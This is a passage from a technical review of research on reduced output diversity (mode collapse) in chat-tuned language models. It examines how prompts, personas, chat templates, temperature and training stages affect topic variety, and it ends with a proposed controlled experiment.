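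But besides a collection of texts, models in a family usually share a developer's rewards, data selection methods and prompt formats, and sometimes a teacher model. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could also make a model write about programming and mathematics, even if its pretraining text contained no more of them than other models' did. The study includes no base models or intermediate checkpoints, so it can't show at which stage of training a preference appeared.

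The preferences are also weak evidence of what a model knows. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of samples, yet Kwon and Zou note that it does not necessarily perform worse than the other models on legal tests. A subject's rarity in the output is therefore not evidence that it was rare in the training data. Tracing the exam questions to a source would require access to the training data, which Hamilton and Mimno had for the lighthouse stories, and then a training run without the suspected texts.

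The results also show that a model's apparent favourite subjects depend heavily on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues invited chat models to write about anything, the models mostly wrote contemplative essays instead. Neither result reveals a single preference that holds for every prompt.

### Instructions to be creative and to avoid repetition

Users can't usually remove a template, but they can change the words inside it. Yun and colleagues added an instruction to be creative to the templated prompt of a small Llama model. The effective number of news topics rose from 1.4 to 4.8, close to the plain prompt's 5.4. Travel recommendations rose from 8 to 33, well above the plain prompt's 23. Book recommendations fell from 8.6 to 2.6, possibly because the model has a few standard answers to requests for creative book choices. For stories, the instruction barely helped. In two of the three tasks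 that measured topics, the instruction brought variety close to or above the plain prompt's level, although the researchers conclude that wording can't easily overcome the template.

Changing the system prompt had a smaller effect in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), which compared many models' answers on creativity tests. The variability score was 0.503 with a system prompt that demanded imaginative thinking and 0.492 with one that described a robot with bland and soulless answers. People's answers varied much more than the models' under every system prompt. The score pools answers from different models, so it shows that a shared instruction to be creative doesn't push them far apart. Each model could still have moved to new ideas if the others moved to similar ones.

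Some changes in prompt wording have opposite effects on different models. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) reports that naming a test of divergent thinking in the prompt improved the scores of Claude 3.5 and Grok 2 but lowered those of a small DeepSeek model.

Giving a model more context does not reliably help either. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) added earlier stories to the prompt and told models to avoid them, but the new stories remained about as homogeneous as before. This seems to conflict with the gains from verbalised sampling, where a model can also see its earlier answers, but the tasks differ. Each story here had to follow a premise from a Reddit writing forum, and the study measured how similar its plot and theme were to those of other writers' stories, so a new setting or character would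 have little effect on the result.

Their study also has a human baseline. For each premise, they used pairs of human stories that appeared within 15 minutes of each other, so that the second author was unlikely to have copied the first. They tested which of two candidate stories was closer to a reference story. For most of the ten models, a second story by the same model was closer than stories by other writers 80% to 90% of the time. When the reference was human, the second human story was closer only 30.8% of the time. The prompts specified a premise, so the result concerns how narrowly models develop a given premise, not which subject they choose.

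### Personas and paraphrases

Asking a model to write as a particular person adds information that can vary between requests. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) selects or generates sets of personas that differ widely from one another. On a task that asks for unusual uses of a tin can, the model produced a broader range of ideas with these personas than with the request alone. *Persona Generators* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to improve the program that writes the personas. On two open-ended writing tasks, one of them comedy, the texts were more varied in meaning than those of any baseline, including one that gave the model only a person's name.

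Using different personas seems to matter more for variety than describing each one in detail. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that personas made the wording of answers to creative prompts more varied, but only with larger models, and that finely detailed descriptions did not noticeably add to the effect. The study did not measure topics.

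If 50 personas each led to one fixed topic, the collection could contain 50 topics, but a user who kept the same persona would always get the same topic. This may be enough for someone building a dataset. It moves the choice of topics from the model to the person or program that writes the personas.

Minor wording changes generally have less effect. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) compared a restricted and a freer prompt for stories based on proverbs. With the freer prompt, the models' stories were slightly less similar to one another, but the same pairs of models still produced the most similar stories.

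*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* comes closest to comparing the effects of prompts and models. It gave 12 models ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle, with 100 answers to each version. Software scored the originality of the answers, and a statistical model then divided the variation in originality and in the number of ideas by source.

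| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Particular combinations of prompt and model | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated sampling | 11% | 34% |

Telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet raised originality, as did asking it to avoid generic ideas or to think across several fields. Paraphrasing the prompt, reordering its information and adding spelling mistakes had no significant effect. But a formatting rule that banned titles and colons led the models to reuse the same phrasings, and the share of unique ideas fell by 5.9 percentage points.

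The 36% depends on which prompts the researchers chose. Four of the ten were minor variations, designed to test whether small changes matter, and prompts would probably have accounted for a larger share if the changes had been more substantial. The percentages also don't measure topic range, because they break down only the variation in originality and in the number of ideas. For example, a model could produce a hundred highly original uses for a bottle that all involve gardening.

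## Separating training effects from prompt effects

Comparisons between a base model and its chat-tuned version usually change both the training and the prompt. The base model receives plain text to continue, while the tuned model receives an instruction inside a chat template. If the tuned model writes about fewer topics, the cause could be the training, the template or both.

### Crossing the model with the format

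Testing both models in both prompt formats, a two-by-two design, separates the effect of training from the effect of the prompt. The table illustrates this with invented values for the effective number of topics.

| | Plain prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 30 |
| Chat-tuned model | 20 | 5 |

The usual comparison covers only the 40 effective topics before either change and the 5 after both, an eightfold fall. A log scale is a natural way to divide this fall, because the logarithm of the effective number of topics is the entropy. Training's share then depends on which change comes first. If training changes first, it halves the number of topics from 40 to 20 and the template cuts it to 5, so training accounts for ln 2/ln 8, or 33% of the fall. If the template changes first, the number drops from 40 to 30 and training cuts it to 5, so training accounts for ln 6/ln 8,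 or 86%.

Both calculations are correct. They differ because the template removes a quarter of the base model's topics but three-quarters of the tuned model's, which statisticians call an interaction. Without the interaction, the tuned model would have 15 topics with the template (half of 30) instead of 5. This factor of three appears only when training and the template are combined, so there is no unique way to divide it between them. Averaging the two orders gives training 60%, but splitting the interaction equally is only a convention. Training's share also depends on the scale, since counting in topics instead of logarithms makes it 57% of the fall if training changes first and 71% if it changes second. A study should therefore report all four topic counts instead of a single percentage.

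A template that acts as a learned cue would produce this kind of interaction. Training would then cause most of the fall, but a user could undo much of it by removing the template.

### Experiments with three of the four combinations

Published studies often don't test the base model with a template. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested base models without a template and tuned models with and without one, using eight pairs of base and tuned models with up to 9 billion parameters. The prompts invited the models to describe themselves, and a judge model recorded whether each answer contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just an AI", or a claim of experience, such as "I feel".

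| | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

In the second row, with a plain prompt, the tuned models claimed experience nearly three times as often as the base models. The template then almost eliminated these claims, so the usual comparison, between the first and last columns, misleadingly suggests that training made them slightly rarer. The study concerns self-description, but training could also make a theme in stories more common and the template could then suppress it.

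Peeperkorn and colleagues used the same three combinations for stories. With the plain prompt, all five tuned models scored lower than their base models on every measure of diversity within a prompt. Adding the template typically lowered the scores further. This is good evidence that training narrows stories even without the template. But a design with three combinations can only measure the effect of training before the template is added. In the invented example, that order attributes a 33% share to training instead of 86%.

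The missing combination, a base model with a chat template, would be hard to interpret because base models differ in how well they know the template. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-8B already uses its chat template correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B would not follow one until the researchers also trained its output layer. The same test would therefore give one model a familiar format and the other an unfamiliar one. A plain-text dialogue with "User" and "Assistant" before each turn might be a fairer test, since base models have been trained on web text that contains such dialogues.

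Wording alone could plausibly have an effect. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures a branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens (the exponential of the average entropy per token). Tuning typically reduced it by a factor of two to five. But it also fell rapidly when an untuned base model was given a short opening in the style of a tuned model's answer.

Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out the template. *LLM DNA* (2025) recommends this for comparing base and tuned models, because doing so raised accuracy by 1% to 3% when predicting which models are related. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) gave base and tuned Qwen models the same plain prompt to test how well their preferences matched a reference ranking, then repeated the test with a template. The tuned models matched the ranking better in both formats,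 but the template made the margin much larger for two of them. A plain-prompt comparison therefore isolates the effect of training, but the size of that effect may differ with the templated prompts people use.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Researchers can also hold the prompt fixed while varying the amount of tuning in the weights. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* after noticing an odd failure in GPT-4o. When they asked it to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

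The error is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and intended shares. If A's intended share is 70%, always choosing A gives an error of 0.3. Across five such tasks, GPT-4o's average error was 0.52 with a simple request and at least 0.43 with seven other prompts, including one that described the model's bias and asked it to compensate. The average error was 0.03 when GPT-4o instead listed 20 choices in one answer or wrote down the probabilities.

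Since the prompt states the intended shares, the model can describe them by doing little more than copying. A test on 100 opinion-survey questions is more informative because the model had to supply the shares itself. When GPT-4o answered each question once for each of 100 personas, the average distance from the real survey results was 0.46. When it estimated the distribution of answers directly, the distance was 0.22. The second request is structured like verbalised sampling and did about as well. A tuned model can therefore hold better information about a range of answers than its separate answers reflect.

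Jang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 to find out whether tuning was responsible. The tuned models had higher average errors in all three families, although the tuned Llama model did better than its base on the choice between A and B. As usual, the comparison confounds tuning with prompt format, because the base models received plain text and the tuned models received a template. It also confounds tuning with the use of examples, because only the base models received three worked examples.

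A further experiment removed both differences. If θ stands for a model's weights, the researchers built a series of models with

θ = θ_base + α(θ_tuned − θ_base)

and gave each of them the same three examples in plain text. Setting α to 0 gives the base model and setting it to 1 gives the tuned model. A value above 1 exaggerates the tuning.

| α | Error, OLMo 2 (base to SFT) | Error, Qwen 2.5 (base to fully tuned) |
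|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The error rose with α even though the prompt never changed. Switching the tuned Qwen model to the template without examples raised its error further, to 0.540, so about three-quarters of the full gap was already present with a fixed prompt. For OLMo 2, the switch made almost no difference (0.317 and 0.321). Additional training alone does not seem to be the cause, because a version of Qwen 2.5 with further pretraining on code had a slightly lower error than the base model.

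These results are strong evidence that tuning concentrates a model's answers regardless of format. The endpoints matter more than the intermediate values, because the intermediate values come from blended weights that no training run produced. But the tasks were choices among a few letters or digits, and nobody has run the same experiment on story topics.

### Temperature and the limits of calibration

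Temperature is another confound. If researchers sample a base model and a tuned model at the same temperature, some of the gap between them might disappear at a higher one. For the choice between A and B, the gap would not disappear at any usable temperature. GPT-4o's scores for the two letters differed by more than 14, so a 70:30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2.

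In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined why higher temperatures restore so little variety. They define validity as the total probability the model assigns to acceptable responses, and diversity as the effective number of acceptable responses divided by the number that exist. A model that named each of the 50 states equally often, and nothing else, when asked to name a US state would score 1 on both.

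They then distinguish two ways next-token probabilities can fall short. A model has good order calibration if every token that can lead to an acceptable response ranks above every token that can't. It has good shape calibration if each token's probability is proportional to the number of acceptable responses that begin with it.

Poor shape limits diversity even when the order is perfect. Suppose two next tokens are acceptable, and each token in the ranking is a tenth as likely as the one before. Unacceptable tokens have a total probability of 1%, but the acceptable ones split the rest 91% to 9%, so their effective number is 1.36 instead of 2. After ten such steps, the response is still acceptable 90% of the time, but diversity is only 2% of its maximum (0.68¹⁰). A higher temperature would even out the split but also make unacceptable tokens more likely. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove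 a general version of this result for probabilities that fall by a constant factor with each rank.

One experiment tested how a Qwen model ranks tokens by forcing it to use different tokens near the start of a story, letting it finish, and having a judge model score the result. After the opening word "In", the token ranked 35,007th led to a story about a droid in Darth Vader's castle that scored 10 out of 10. The token ranked 208th turned the opening into "Ineeded" and led to a score of 7. Any cut-off by rank that keeps the first token also keeps the second. Restricting the first two steps to tokens that led to good stories raised average embedding diversity to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best standard method, though the scores varied widely.

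Sometimes a model ranks the acceptable answers first but spreads its probability too unevenly among them. When a Llama chat model named a random state, for example, the states already ranked above all other tokens, so a cut-off that kept exactly as many tokens as there were acceptable ones could achieve perfect validity and diversity.

Base and tuned models are best compared by sampling each at several temperatures and comparing their diversity at equal validity. Banayeeanzade and colleagues warn that comparing sampling methods at a single temperature can mislead, and the same reasoning applies to comparing models. Their study of 14 models locates the limit on diversity in the token probabilities, but they do not determine which stage of training produces it.

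### Irrelevant text and longer answers

Irrelevant text can make a base model look more varied than it is. Suppose half of its answers are relevant and spread evenly over 10 topics, while the other half are irrelevant and spread evenly over 60 other topics. The effective number of topics is 49 for the whole set but 10 for the relevant half. A tuned model with 5 topics has half the variety of the relevant answers, but comparing it with the whole set would suggest that tuning had removed about nine-tenths of the variety.

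Researchers can filter out irrelevant answers and compare equal numbers of relevant ones from each model, since a larger sample can contain more topics. Worked examples in the prompt also keep a base model on task, but they can make it more likely to write about the examples' subjects. Researchers should therefore give both models the same examples and change them from one request to the next.

Length creates the opposite problem, because a tuned model may put into one answer what a base model spreads over several. If each base-model answer gives one of five ways to manage time and each tuned answer lists all five, the tuned answers will be nearly identical even though each contains more ideas. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that this pattern and the removal of unhelpful text largely explain the apparent loss of diversity after tuning.

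They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 controversial questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and 50 open-ended ones. Each model answered each question five times. The table shows the average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the middle row, the base model's prompt also contained general instructions and three example conversations.

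| Model and prompt | Controversial questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base, question only | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Base, with example conversations | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Chat, question only | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Changing the prompt alone produced about a third of the rise in overlap on the controversial questions and more than half on the open-ended ones. Some of this may be due to length, because the chat model's answers to the controversial questions were 11 times as long as the base model's, and two long answers to the same question are more likely to share words.

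GPT-4 then rated how fully the chat model's answer covered each base-model answer. When a base answer contained information that the chat answer lacked, the base answer tended to be unhelpful. The chat model also presented both sides of a controversial question more often, while the base model usually took one side.

This explanation works better for advice than for stories, because a reply about managing time can list ten methods, but a story set in a lighthouse rarely has many other settings. Researchers could control for this effect by asking for a single idea or by counting only the first topic in each answer.

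Lake and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could make the base model reproduce the chat model's responses. In the most successful version, they showed it the chat model's answers to similar questions, along with GPT-4's summary of the chat model's answer to the question being tested. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five attempts had an overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's answer, almost the same as the average of 0.34 between two chat answers. On the controversial questions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

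This test is generous because the summary already contained much of the content and the test compared the best of five attempts with an average. It shows that a base model can write such answers when the prompt specifies the content, but not how often it would produce the same content on an open prompt. For example, a base model that writes about lighthouses in one of every hundred stories can still write a lighthouse story on request.

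### The choice of prompts and hidden instructions

Results also depend on whether researchers repeat one prompt or pool the answers to several. If *Z* is the topic and *C* is the wording of the prompt, the entropy of the pooled topics is

H(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *C*) + I(*Z*; *C*)

The first term is the average entropy of the topic when the wording is fixed. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the topic depends on the wording. As with personas, the pooled answers can look varied even if each wording always produces its own single topic.

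The second term can be large. In five open-ended survey tasks with four tuned models, Jang and colleagues found that varying the phrasing between calls raised entropy by 0.98 on average, multiplying the effective number of answers by about 2.7. Changes to spacing, punctuation and the prompt's opening raised entropy by only 0.01. A comparison of models should therefore use the same wordings for each model and report the variety within a wording separately from the pooled variety.

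Commercial chat products add text to the prompt that outsiders can't control. The developer's instructions, the user's saved preferences or details from earlier conversations may come before a request, so "Write a story" may be only a small part of the model's input. The instructions for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality are one example. Such text could make two products differ in the themes they return to, and one product's themes could change over time because of a new instruction rather than new training. Researchers have more control through developers' programming interfaces, where they can usually set the system message themselves, but they can see the complete prompt only if they run the model on their own computers.

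### Data, method and a mistaken attribution

Comparing checkpoints rarely isolates the effect of a training method, even with identical prompts. In OLMo 2, Jang and colleagues found that the average error rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Peeperkorn and colleagues attribute most of the loss of story diversity in two OLMo models to DPO. But each stage changed both the data and the objective, and started from the previous stage's model. The drop in diversity after DPO could come from the way its loss function amplifies preferences or from the themes of its preference pairs. As Jang and colleagues acknowledge, comparing successive stages shows where the damage accumulates but not what each method contributes independently.

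Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an early account of the phenomenon, shows how easily this separation can go wrong. It described OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned successor to the base model davinci. The tuned model answered the question "Are bugs real?" in nearly the same way each time, saying that there is no one answer, and often gave its next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random number, it chose 97 most often, whereas davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The original title attributed the pattern to RLHF.

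OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002, although *Mysteries of mode collapse* assumed it had until several sources prompted a correction. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used a "similar but slightly different" method with the same human feedback data. OpenAI later described the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that had received the top rating. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then reported early experiments in which text-davinci-002 showed more mode collapse than models trained with RLHF.

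The correction rules out RLHF as the cause in that model, but not human preferences, because raters still decided which outputs entered the training data. A dataset of top-rated responses can be narrow before SFT begins. Human feedback can reduce variety through the data or the training objective, and we can't distinguish the two using results from text-davinci-002.

Preference tuning can also affect a model indirectly. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, attributes mode collapse to preference learning but notes that models without RLHF can pick it up from training text that ChatGPT wrote. So even if a developer says it used only SFT, a theme may have originally come from another model's preference tuning.

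The observations in *Mysteries of mode collapse* remain useful whichever training method was used, and some of them concern the prompt. Questions and instructions, the formats most like the tuning data, were very likely to trigger mode collapse. When the prompt imitated a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 produced random numbers more evenly than davinci did. The same code worked much less well in a chat format.

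### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would train many versions of one base model and vary the data, the objective and the format independently. The pretraining data should be public so that researchers can check that the model has not already learned a chat format. They would first teach the model to follow instructions using examples that contain no stories, once in a chat template and once in plain text. All later training would start from these two checkpoints.

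The data would be 10,000 pairs of stories written for bare requests, with quality and length matched across themes. What counts as "narrow data" depends on the training objective. The effect of SFT should depend on the share of chosen stories that are about lighthouses, and the effect of DPO on how often lighthouse stories are chosen over others. The researchers can set the two separately by including pairs in which both stories have a lighthouse, because these pairs raise the share without favouring the theme. Each dataset below has 2,000 mixed pairs, in which only one story is about a lighthouse.

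| Lighthouse share of chosen stories | Lighthouse win rate | Mixed pairs that lighthouses win | Pairs with two lighthouse stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 55% | 1,100 | 900 |
| 60% | 50% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 60% | 55% | 1,100 | 4,900 |

The researchers would train one model on each dataset with SFT, using only the chosen stories, and another with DPO, using the pairs. If SFT only reproduces the share of lighthouse stories among the chosen ones, its models should write about lighthouses 20% or 60% of the time, whatever the win rate. If DPO reaches its theoretical optimum at a β of 0.1, a model that starts with lighthouses in 20% of its stories should stay at 20% when the win rate is 50% and rise to about 65% when it is 55%, whatever the share of lighthouse stories among the chosen ones. If a DPO model narrowed at a win rate of 50%, that would suggest the training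 process was the cause, since the data would contain no preference for the theme.

Combining four datasets, two objectives and two training formats gives 16 models. Each needs at least three training runs with different random seeds, because chance can decide which theme a run settles on. Every model, including the base model, would answer the same bare requests in the chat template, in plain text and as a dialogue written in ordinary words. If the template is a learned cue, models trained with it should return to fewer topics mainly when it is present, and models trained on plain text should do so on plain text. If the layout of a conversation narrows the topics by itself, the base model should show the effect too.

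With 1,000 stories for each run and format, the trained models would write 144,000 stories, fewer than the 256,000 samples that Kwon and Zou collected. A judge model would assign each story a topic from a list fixed in advance, without being shown the story's source, and people would check a sample. The researchers would compare equal numbers of relevant stories at several temperatures and report the effective number of topics and the largest topic's share. They would also report the full list of topics, in case another theme replaces the lighthouse. They should treat each training run, not each story, as one observation. Repeating the experiment with a base model from another family would test whether the result depends on the first model's pretraining.
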